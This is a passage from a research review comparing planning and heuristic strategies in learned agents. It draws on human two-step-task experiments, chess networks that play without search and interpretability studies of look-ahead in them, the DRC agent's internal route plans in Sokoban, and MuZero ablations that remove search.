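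The second pair makes the new task slightly broader than the original, but breadth probably doesn't explain most of the result. When Kool and colleagues kept both pairs and brought back the rare transitions, most of the improvement from making transitions certain disappeared. Akam and colleagues also produced a gap between the planner and the habit learner using a single starting screen. Their reduced task has 80/20 transitions, one option on each coloured screen, and payoff chances of 80% and 20% that swap between the screens from time to time. The tuned planner won 64.9% of rounds and the habit learner 59.4%. This version has one real choice per round instead of two, so if anything it is shorter than the original.

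Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, made an even smaller change to the spaceship task, varying only the order of the starting pairs. In one condition the pair changed on 80% of rounds, and in the other it stayed the same on 80%. Each pair came up half the time in both conditions. Across 500 simulated agents per condition, planning weight correlated weakly with total reward (0.17) when the pairs mostly alternated, and the correlation was indistinguishable from zero (0.04) when they mostly repeated.

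### Whether people plan more when it pays

Kool and colleagues recruited 406 people online and gave about half of them the original task and the rest the new one. Both tasks used the same story about spaceships. The median planning weight was 0.27 on the original task and 0.48 on the new one. On the new task, people with higher planning weights earned more, with a correlation of 0.55. On the original task, the correlation was 0.10, which was not statistically significant.

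In the new task, a line fitted to the results predicts 0.58 points per round for a pure habit learner and 1.25 for a pure planner. For the original task, the same calculation predicts a difference of 0.002 wins per round. These figures come from comparing different people, so differences in attention or learning speed, rather than planning, may explain some of the gap on the new task.

People may also have planned more for reasons other than the extra reward. Kool and colleagues acknowledge that in the new task, transitions are deterministic and people can lose points, and that either feature might prompt planning directly.

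Held and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because all 140 participants finished with the same 125 rounds, in which the starting pair changed half the time. In these final rounds, participants who had started with mostly alternating pairs had an average planning weight of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for those who had started with mostly repeating pairs. But a simpler analysis of when people stayed or switched found no difference between the groups, so the evidence that people learn to tell when planning helps is fairly weak.

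A more basic dispute is over what planning weights measure. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) found in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that people given more detailed instructions made mostly planned choices, with little or no sign of simple habit. They argue that someone who plans with a wrong idea of how the task works can look like a mixture of planner and habit learner. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, their short account of the same research, describes how they came to this view. Their own participants had produced results that neither strategy could explain, apparently because they had misunderstood the task, and rewriting the instructions as a story removed all evidence of habit learning.

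If they are right, part of the rise from 0.27 to 0.48 may have come from the task being easier to understand, since each ship always flies to the same planet. This does not affect the simulations of reward, because the simulated planners had the correct transition probabilities.

Work on a different task supports the idea that noise discourages planning. Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, had people choose a path down a branching tree of treasure chests, each labelled with a number of points. In three experiments with 100 people each, the researchers kept the tree the same size but made the labels unreliable, changed the values of chests further down, or sometimes sent people left when they had chosen right.

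As each kind of noise increased, people earned fewer points and spent less time thinking before their first choice. Thinking time is only an indirect measure of planning. In the best-fitting models, people looked equally far ahead at every noise level, but as noise increased, their choices depended less on the values they saw.

### When a better habit catches up

Raising the reward for planning can also make planning harder to detect. In Akam and colleagues' reduced task, a pure habit learner shows the same pattern of repeating and switching as a planner. When it strongly prefers one option, that option is usually the right one, and right choices produce more wins after common transitions and more losses after rare ones. The habit learner tends to repeat its choice after these rounds because its preference was already strong, not because it took the transition into account. Correcting statistically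 for whether the choice was right removes the false signal. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) likewise shows that small design changes can make purely habitual agents look like planners.

The 5.5-point lead in the reduced task also overstates planning's reward advantage over heuristics, because the ordinary habit learner is not the best heuristic. Akam and colleagues tried two that earned more. One uses only the last round, always choosing A after a win on pink or a loss on blue and B otherwise. The other uses the history of wins and losses to estimate which screen is currently the good one, then picks the option that a stored rule assigns to that screen. Its win rate was not significantly different from the planner's, although it never works out where A or B will lead.

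The same approach should work for the spaceships. An agent could keep a running estimate of how much reward each planet gives, as the planner does, and store four rules, one for each combination of which planet is better and which pair of spaceships is offered. It would then make the planner's choices without predicting where any spaceship would fly. This is amortised planning on a tiny scale, and people may do something similar. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) cites evidence that, after long training, people continue to make planner-like choices even when distracted by a second mental task, which normally disrupts planning.

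That 2021 study blocked the shortcut in its own version of the task by reversing the transitions from time to time. A rule such as "after a win on pink, choose A" fails once A leads mainly to blue. A heuristic could also track which way the transitions currently run, but it would then need twice as many rules, which is the growth Ginsberg warned about. In a task this small the rules still fit easily in memory, so the planner outperforms a simple habit learner only until training produces those rules.

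## Chess: strong play without search

The two-step task is small enough that a few stored rules can match a planner. Chess also has one fixed set of rules, but its games last dozens of moves, and the consequences of a bad move may appear much later. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues named chess, Go and shogi as tasks that heuristics tuned in training might never handle adequately. They conjectured that a network would need something like tree search to play chess well, at least under reasonable computational constraints, because the best programs relied on a tree search that programmers had written by hand.

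### Learning from Stockfish

Five years later, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained networks that play chess well without a search program (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024). They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and ran Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, on every position. Stockfish, which searches through possible continuations, spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move to estimate the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days.

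The researchers then trained three transformers, with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters, to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move alone. In a game, the network scores every legal move and the program plays the highest-scoring one. Memorised positions can't explain how well this works, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that isn't in the training data, and only 1.33% of the starting positions in the puzzle test were in it.

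The largest model solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles and reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap: humans tend to resign lost positions while programs play on; programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely; and the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) think the evidence doesn't justify calling any searchless network "grandmaster", since nobody has tested one at classical time controls.

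The network also had two problems during games. It receives only the current position, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. In winning positions, many moves score close to 100%, so the network may switch between winning plans without finishing any of them. The researchers added a check for repetition and used Stockfish, a search engine, to finish some of the wins. If the top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed, Stockfish chose among them.

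In a tournament between programs, the largest model finished 412 rating points below the version of Stockfish it had learned from. Ruoss and colleagues do not know whether a larger model would close that gap.

### Searchless play in 2026

Other networks have since outperformed that model. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (*Chessformer*, 2026) built a 191-million-parameter network for the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, with a design that suits the way chess pieces move. When it plays its top move after a single evaluation, its rating is 2374, which is 75 points above the 270-million-parameter model, and it uses about one fifty-sixth of the computation per move. When it evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the best, its rating rises to 2466 and it solves 97.2% of the puzzles.

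Chessformer learned to imitate the results of a search, and Miłosz and colleagues reasoned that the best moves for a player without search might differ from those a search would choose. They trained it further by having it play itself without search. Their best version gained about 17 rating points, with a margin of error of 8, and they warn that picking the best of many versions probably inflates even this small gain.

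Their tests on forced checkmates show where play without search fails. The second column below gives the share of puzzles the original network solved by playing a correct move at every turn. A longer mate gives the network more chances to make a mistake, so the third column divides each share by the one above it. The result roughly estimates how often the network finds the *first* move, if the position after it is about as hard as a typical shorter puzzle.

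| Forced mate in | Whole puzzle solved | First move found (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% | 75% |

The third column falls by about 25 points, which suggests that the network gets worse as consequences become more distant. If slips at each step were the only problem, the column would stay roughly level.

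### Adding search to the same network

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself, combines a neural network with *Monte Carlo tree search*. Leela follows the same approach. The network's policy output proposes moves, and its value output estimates who will win. The search uses both to choose which lines to extend, then plays the move it has explored most. The network can also play without search, so Ruoss and colleagues could measure what the search adds.

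| System | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy output only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value output only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 search simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy output only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value output only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 search simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |

Compared with playing from the policy output alone, search adds 693 rating points for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela. By the standard rating formula, AlphaZero with search would score about 98% against its policy-only version, and Leela about 96%, counting a draw as half a win. The value-only players already search a little, since they compare the positions each legal move leads to. That one-move comparison accounts for 215 of AlphaZero's 693 points and 126 of Leela's 566.

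This comparison is unusually clean because the network and its training stay the same. But it doesn't measure the reward gap as defined earlier, which also requires both players to use the same amount of computation at run time. A search with 400 simulations needs hundreds of network evaluations per move, while the policy player needs one. A fairer comparison would use the extra computation for a larger or better-trained network without search.

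*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method. On a 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search. If the same rate held for chess, which is only an assumption, making up for a 400-fold cut in search would take about 160 times as much training. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain, and suggests that the difference between them is that search only has to improve the move in one position, whereas training has to improve play across all positions. But a program is trained once and searches at every move, so the case for training grows stronger the more games it plays.

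Search may also add less when the network is better. Chessformer's policy output is rated 278 points above an older Leela network's, but putting Chessformer into the full engine added only a little over 100 points. The two figures come from different tournaments, and strong engines draw many of their games, which could shrink the second figure. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela with search, but subtracting Chessformer's 2374 from them would be meaningless because they come from a different pool of opponents.

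### Planning done in advance

Miłosz and colleagues point out that the strong searchless networks all learned from a stronger but slower teacher. Ruoss's transformer learned from Stockfish, and Chessformer from games in which an earlier Leela network searched 600 positions before every move. Their skill is therefore amortised planning, with a chess engine as the planner.

A heuristic can tie with a planner on a task that seems to demand planning. On the puzzle test, the 270-million-parameter transformer solved 95.4% and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%. The transformer could do this without searching because Stockfish had already done the planning, in 15.3 billion short searches, and the network had stored an approximation of the results. The similar scores therefore don't show that the puzzles require no planning. Once a network has learned such heuristics, adding search earns it little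 extra reward, even though it could not have learned them without a searcher.

In whole games, AlphaZero with search was 171 points stronger, despite the tie on puzzles. Every puzzle has one clearly winning line, but a game also includes many quieter decisions, where small errors add up.

It is less clear how well heuristics would do if they weren't learned from an engine that searches. One of the few clues comes from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model trained on text rather than engine evaluations. Ruoss and colleagues measured its rating at 1755 against programs on Lichess, and it solved 66.5% of the puzzles. Those results are far below the transformer's, but the two models differ in many other ways. Also, any human games in the language model's training text were played by people who plan.

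### Look-ahead inside the network

A network without a search program might still look ahead within a single evaluation. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network keeps separate internal values, or activations, for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could study one square at a time. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because these were less likely to be solvable with simple patterns.

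Their main method was *activation patching*. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of the position in which a different move was best. They copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run and measured how far the probability of the correct move fell.

One important square was where the player's next move would land after the opponent's reply. Patching it in the tenth layer reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's landing square, which naturally matter, the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. Information about a future move was therefore influencing the choice of the present one.

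Two other tests supported this. The researchers found a component that carries information from the later move's landing square back to that of the first move. Setting that one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar values, reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a simple classifier to predict the later move's landing square from the network's activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% using a copy of the network with random weights.

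Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search because they followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines. Their puzzles contain an unusual number of sacrifices, and the effects were weaker in positions where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested directly whether the network compares lines of play, using 609 positions in which it was split about evenly between two good moves. Disturbing the activations for a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as we would expect if it were weighing the consequences of both. Cruz also found faint traces of the player's fourth move, but accepts that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

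The network does not perform a reliable search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined a newer Leela network and found largely separate internal pathways for different candidate moves. In one position with a checkmate in one move, the network gave the mate a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. A program that tried every legal move would have found the mate. The paper traced the mistake to the network giving too much weight to defence.

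Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer of the network favoured the correct move but the final output did not. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found still operated in these positions, but the last layers shifted towards safer moves. When the researchers adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

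In 97% of these puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose, so comparing those two positions would have corrected nearly every mistake. The full engine makes such comparisons, and it solved the puzzles when given enough search. At least in these positions, search helps more by making the network's choice of move agree with its existing evaluations than by adding new knowledge about chess.

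### What "without search" means

A network that plays "without search" has no search program around it, but its own computation may still include search. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, for example, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on chess and three other board games, then taught it to write out a small search tree as text before giving its move. No outside program directs this search, but the model still generates and compares lines of play, and it plays better with a larger search budget.

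Leela's network has only 15 layers in which to calculate, and it appears to use some of them to look ahead in difficult positions, though less explicitly than a search algorithm does. It probably falls somewhere between heuristics and planning. Jenner and colleagues think the same may be true of Ruoss's transformer, which is similar in design and strength.

The 566 points that search adds to Leela could therefore understate or overstate the gap between a planner and a player using pure heuristics. If internal look-ahead makes the policy player stronger, a player with no look-ahead at all would be further behind. But the planner also uses more compute, which makes its lead look too large. The ratings alone aren't enough to determine which effect is larger.

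The 2019 conjecture has partly held up. A network that plays chess well learned to look ahead, although the evidence doesn't show that it performs a tree search. The network learned by copying the results of searches, so we can't tell from it whether reward alone would produce planning. Agents that learn the puzzle game Sokoban from reward alone provide a better test.

### Length without breadth

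Chess shows that a planner can gain a large advantage on a single task, without training on many different ones. A chess player has to foresee consequences several moves away, and the opponent's replies keep producing positions that no stored list covers. The number of moves alone does not explain the advantage, since a long task may need no planning. The checkmate puzzles suggest that foresight matters, because accuracy falls as the puzzles require looking further ahead, while the rules and the network stay the same. The premise that longer tasks favour planners therefore looks sounder if "longer" means that the task requires looking further ahead.

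Chess does not completely separate task length from task breadth, because its positions call for very different behaviour. When Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of Chessformer only on puzzles, a narrow range of positions, it became a specialist. It solved 96.8% of their puzzle set, more than any other version, but lost about 258 rating points in ordinary play.

Training on chess also doesn't reward a general ability to plan. The searches in AlphaZero and Leela get the legal moves and their results from a chess program, so they can't plan in a task whose rules nobody has programmed. A long, narrow task can strongly reward planning without rewarding the ability to plan in other tasks.

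## Sokoban: planning learned by an agent with no built-in planner

The Sokoban agents learned from reward alone, whereas the searchless chess networks learned by copying a program that searches. Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull. A program can generate as many levels as researchers want, all with the same rules.

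### Why a bad push can lose the puzzle

Some fatal pushes are easy to spot. A box in a corner can never leave it, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A single stored rule against pushing boxes into corners without targets is enough to avoid this.

Other fatal pushes earn an immediate reward. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built 200 levels in which one box is next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns a reward but seals the corridor, making the level unsolvable. The agent can only detect the problem by working out how it will reach the far box later. A rule against blocking corridors would handle these levels, but in an ordinary level almost any square may be on a route needed for another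 box.

In the standard version, the agent earns 1 point for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for each box it takes off a target and 0.01 for each move. With four boxes, a solution in 30 moves earns 13.7 points. An agent that gets its last box stuck and keeps moving until the 120-move limit earns at most 1.8. If the agent could pull boxes, it could undo the bad push in a few moves and lose only a few hundredths of a point. Because it can't, it has to foresee the problem before it pushes, which makes look-ahead depth large in Sokoban.

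A table of moves would also be very large. One player and four boxes can be arranged on an open 8 × 8 grid in about 38 million ways, and each new layout of walls and targets would need its own table.

### The 2019 agent

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) tested whether an agent could learn to plan without a built-in world model or search procedure. "Model-free" describes how the agent was trained, and the trained agent may still choose differently from the habit learner in the two-step task.

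The network, called DRC, keeps a small set of numbers for every square of the puzzle and repeatedly updates them using the numbers for neighbouring squares. The main version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It is *recurrent*, meaning it carries its internal state from one move to the next, so it can continue a calculation it started earlier.

The researchers trained the agent on 900,000 generated levels and tested it on new ones. They compared it with other general-purpose networks and with three designs that had some planning structure built in.

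| Network | Built-in planning structure | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | none | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (not recurrent) | none | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network (not recurrent) | none | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | simulates futures with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| Recurrent network without a grid layout | none | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | shaped like a search tree | 1% | 57% |
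| VIN | repeatedly updates the value of each location | 12% | 56% |

These results show that three planning designs from 2016 and 2017 were poor ways to build planning into an agent, not that planning is useless in Sokoban. I2A had also scored 90% in its original paper, under somewhat different training conditions. On the simpler task of finding a route across a grid, VIN learned faster than DRC at first, solving 80% of levels after a million steps while DRC solved 30%. By ten million steps, DRC had overtaken it, solving 99% of levels compared with VIN's 97%.

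A real search program, however, solved more levels than the learned agent. On the hardest set, a tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94% in 10 hours, while a larger DRC network solved 80% in under 48 minutes. Because the search ran more than twelve times as long, the 14-point difference does not cleanly measure the reward gap.

### Thinking before the first move

Guez and colleagues also made trained agents wait for up to ten steps before their first move. The network kept computing during the wait, while the puzzle stayed the same. On *medium* levels, which an earlier trained agent had failed to solve in ten attempts, the waiting agents solved about 5% more. The recurrent network without a grid layout gained nothing from waiting.

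Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of DRC and found a similar gain of 4.7% from six thinking steps. On the levels that the agent solved only with these extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't get them. The same weakness was starker on the 200 corridor levels, where Bush and colleagues' agent solved none when it had to move immediately but the vast majority when it had enough thinking time.

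Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first five moves. Their version of the game gives a penalty of 0.1 for every move, so circling lowers the agent's reward unless it helps in some other way. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers retrained the agent with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty, it replaced many of the circles with waiting. Most of the circling therefore seems to give the agent more computation before an irreversible push, and training rewarded it.

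### Reading the plan

Extra computation could also help an agent that uses heuristics, so these results don't prove that DRC plans. Bush and colleagues looked inside the network for a plan. For each square, they asked whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction the next such push would go. They trained a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier, to predict the answer from the 32 numbers that one layer of the network holds for that square.

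In the second layer, the probes' F1 scores for the four push directions were between 0.91 and 0.93. F1 penalises both false alarms and missed moves, and equals 1 for perfect predictions. A probe that read the puzzle itself scored only about 0.4, even when it could see the neighbouring squares. Most of the information about future pushes therefore came from the network's computation and not from the probe.

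The predicted pushes formed connected routes from boxes to targets. During thinking steps, these routes became more accurate, and some changed after running into an obstacle. The plan is more like a map with arrows than a list of moves. Probes trained to predict the agent's action, say, five steps ahead did only slightly better than probes that read the raw puzzle.

Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 probes predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. But prediction alone is weak evidence of planning, because a network can hold information it never uses.

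### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues changed the stored plan to see whether the agent's behaviour would change too. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probe's direction vectors to the network's activations. One vector marked the short route as unused, and another pointed the agent towards the start of the long one.

When they did this in the third layer, the agent walked the longer route and solved the level in 98.8% of cases. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 27.8% of cases on average, with very wide variation. For routes along which the agent pushed a box, the third-layer changes succeeded in 80.6% of cases and random vectors in 4.1%. Changes to the first layer worked less well for boxes, succeeding in 56.2% of cases, compared with 31.5% for random vectors.

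Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder version of this test on difficult standard levels. They could redirect a box in at least one of the three alternative directions 82.5% of the time, but the average success rate across all three was 49.3%. Attempts tended to fail when the new direction would have trapped the box. When the researchers forced a bad plan and then stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it, which a fixed list of moves would not do.

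### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, traces the calculation through the network's weights and shows that probes were unnecessary. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. Many correspond to a single direction, such as "a box on this square will go right". Some cover roughly the next ten steps and others steps 10 to 50, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times.

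The network builds a route in stages:

1. It marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. Its weights extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It prefers straight lines and turns mainly when it can't continue.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and weaken it, so that another route can grow.
4. If two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

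The second stage requires a small world model, because the weights encode where a push in each direction will move a box. The researchers tested the third stage by changing the negative values at a wall in a large level to positive ones. The network then planned a route through the wall.

They also erased what the network had stored from earlier steps. Erasing it from the 59 channels that hold routes cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing it from a random 37 of the route channels, to match the size of the other group, still cut the share by 41.3%.

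It is less settled whether this planning amounts to search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. They found no stored value for each plan, and the thinking time a level needed did not correspond to the amount of work the route-finding algorithm A* needed to solve it. The 2025 paper takes a stronger position and presents the agent as a working example of a mesa-optimizer, the learned optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues predicted in 2019.

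One experiment shows how crudely the network can compare plans. The researchers started it with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route. It doesn't seem to measure length, and shorter routes are normally chosen because they connect first.

By this report's definition, the agent is still a planner, because it compares routes by whether they lead a box to a target or run into a wall. But it uses heuristics to decide which routes to extend and which to keep. It is much closer to the planning end of the scale than a set of stored moves, but noticeably further from it than a program that calculates the value of every plan.

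### When planning appeared in training

The agent's stored plans largely formed during the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. Bush and colleagues examined it after every million steps in this period, and the versions with clearer plans also gained the most from thinking time.

In the 2025 study, the mechanism that lets one direction suppress another was in place after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps, less than 1% of the total. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and route-building weights in four more networks they trained from different random starting points.

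The timing suggests that the agent did not first exhaust a large collection of heuristics and then turn to planning, but we can't tell why from the timing alone. Planning may have earned more reward from the start, or this kind of network may make planning easy to learn.

The benefit of thinking time grew mostly in the first 70 million training steps, then levelled off on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the agent learned better heuristics for when to stop and think, which would mean that planning and heuristics developed together.

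### How much worse are networks without recurrence?

The 2024 study compared DRC with a ResNet, which starts its calculation from scratch at every move. Both were trained on ordinary levels, then tested on new ordinary levels and on the medium set.

| Training steps | Ordinary levels, ResNet | Ordinary levels, DRC | Medium levels, ResNet | Medium levels, DRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8% | 95.4% | 18.6% | 47.9% |
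| 500 million | 93.1% | 97.9% | 39.7% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 95.4% | 99.2% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 97.9% | 99.3% | 59.4% | 76.6% |

The ResNet ends 1.4 points behind on ordinary levels and 17.2 points behind on medium ones. Size doesn't explain this, because the ResNet has 3.07 million parameters and DRC has 1.29 million. (The 2019 paper lists very different sizes, but its authors later confirmed that some of them were typographical errors.)

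The 17-point gap shows the value of carrying a plan over from one move to the next and improving it, more than the value of planning itself, because the ResNet also stores a plan. A probe predicted the ResNet's future box moves with an F1 score of 0.845, close to the 0.864 for DRC, although the two tests used different levels. Bush and colleagues found preliminary evidence of planning in another ResNet, whose plans improved from layer to layer.

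Recurrence alone is not enough for a high score. A smaller DRC, with one layer that runs once per move, did worse than the ResNet on medium levels. It also stored plans, but they were less reliable for distant moves.

The difference in reward is also small on the ordinary levels the agents trained on. After 2 billion steps, DRC averaged 10.52 points per level and the ResNet averaged 10.29. On medium levels, DRC averaged 4.52 and the ResNet averaged 1.16. When most training levels are easy, a difference in planning ability can have little effect on average reward, even if it is obvious on harder levels.

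### Breadth, irreversible moves or architecture?

Guez and colleagues trained agents on 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 levels, which gives some evidence about breadth. Unlike the maze agent, which did best with few tasks, the agents trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share even of the levels they had trained on. The researchers think a larger set includes more easy levels, where the agent learns skills it needs for the hard ones. More variety may therefore help training find a good policy, whether or not the network could have stored solutions.

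When trained on 10,000 levels, the main network did 6.5 points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while the one-layer version did 33.5 points worse. The main network evidently learned something that applies beyond its training levels. But the researchers who looked for plans inside these agents used networks trained on all 900,000 levels, so we can't tell from their studies how many levels planning requires.

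The case that irreversible moves encourage planning is based on the agents giving up some reward for extra time, which they use to avoid early pushes that would ruin the level. None of these studies tested this directly by training the same network on a version of Sokoban that allows pulling, then checking whether it still forms plans and how far ahead they extend.

Architecture affects how well an agent plans. DRC's layout matches the game because each part of the network corresponds to a square and passes information to its neighbours, just as a route grows from one square to the next. The recurrent network without this layout solved only 74% of levels. The ResNets, which have the grid layout but no recurrence, also formed plans, so recurrence isn't essential. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

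All three probably contributed. Varied levels made fixed routes useless, irreversible pushes made foresight valuable, and the grid layout made a route-building procedure easy to learn. The evidence isn't good enough to say how much each one mattered.

### Boxes only, or other goals?

The learned procedure still works on puzzles quite different from those in training. Agents trained with four boxes lost only 3.5 points when they had to place seven, while the one-layer version lost 18.5. Bush and colleagues' agent still drew routes when the researchers removed the player from the grid, and it changed its routes when walls appeared or disappeared.

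DRC's output stage accepts only a 10 × 10 grid, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes that read the next move from the network. The modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were more than 10 squares in both width and height. On a simple zigzag course, it succeeded on grids up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger ones, however much thinking time it had. The 2025 paper traced such failures to a signal that fades as a route gets longer. Strengthening some of the weights by 20% extended the limit to 25 × 25 without further training. The planning procedure could therefore handle longer routes, but training had tuned it to short ones.

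All these tests keep the same goal. The network can take boxes to targets wherever they are, but the targets and boxes are built into the first stage of its calculation. None of these studies tested a trained agent on a different goal under the same rules, such as clearing a path to an exit or keeping the boxes away from the targets. Its knowledge of how boxes move might help with such tasks, but the agent has no way to receive a new goal.

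Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of network from scratch on Mini PacMan, in which the player eats food in a maze while ghosts give chase. They found little sign of a plan for the whole episode, but they could use probes to predict which squares the agent would visit over the next 16 steps. These preliminary results suggest that the training method can produce planning in a game other than Sokoban, but they don't show that an agent trained on Sokoban could use its planning in Mini PacMan.

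## Reactive and planning controllers compared on the same tasks

The Sokoban agents plan inside a single network, so researchers can't switch off the planning and leave everything else intact. Other agents, such as AlphaZero, keep the search procedure separate from a *reactive* policy, which maps observations directly to actions without searching. Researchers can therefore let either one choose the actions and compare the scores.

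### Taking search away from MuZero

MuZero, a DeepMind program, learns a world model and uses it to run a Monte Carlo tree search. The search chooses actions during testing, chooses actions during training (which determines what experience the program learns from), and produces the answers that the network learns to copy.

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched these uses of planning on and off. They tested eight tasks: two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man called Minipacman, Sokoban, Go on a 9 × 9 board, and three tasks in which the agent controls a simulated body. In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained network and 100 is the score of the full program.

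| Use of deep search | Median score over the eight tasks |
|---|---|
| None (the model looks one step ahead during training) | 46.7 |
| Producing answers to copy | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions in training | 66.7 |
| Both uses in training | 90.3 |
| Both uses in training, and choosing actions in tests | 100 |

Most of the benefit came from search during training. A policy that had learned from search kept about nine-tenths of the full score when it acted without search. This is amortised planning, as in the searchless chess networks, except that MuZero learned from its own search.

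Scores on two of the eight tasks fell much more than the median when search was removed at test time. In Go, the agent's win rate against a strong amateur-level program fell from 72% to 40%. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part pendulum upright and earns reward only near the top, the score fell from 620 to 203. The agent kept at least 87% of its score on each of the other six tasks, including Sokoban, where it solved 97% of levels with search and 85% without.

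As with the chess engines, the searching agent used far more computation, running 150 simulations before each move in Go and 50 before each action in Acrobot.

Deep search was often unnecessary even in training. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents with search limited to one, two, three or five steps, then tested the resulting policies without search. Two steps were enough for reasonable performance even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper search still helped in Sokoban, Go, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, but it hurt in Minipacman and had no clear effect in the other three tasks. A two-step search can still account for much later consequences, because MuZero's network estimates the value of the position where the search stops.

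### Search in unfamiliar mazes

A planner might have a larger advantage in situations that were not in the reactive policy's training. To test this, Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and evaluated them on new ones. Searching with the learned model raised scores very slightly when agents used up to 125 simulations per move. With more simulations, scores dropped sharply as errors in the model accumulated.

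When the researchers replaced the learned model with the game's exact simulator, search helped somewhat more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. But scores levelled off well below those of agents trained directly on the type of maze used in the test.

An accurate simulator wasn't enough because the search also relies on the network to suggest moves and judge positions. In another test, the researchers replaced this search with one that ignored the network's suggestions and tried every action in turn, and performance collapsed even with the exact simulator. The value estimates were apparently unreliable for moves that the policy rarely made, and the new search kept evaluating those moves.

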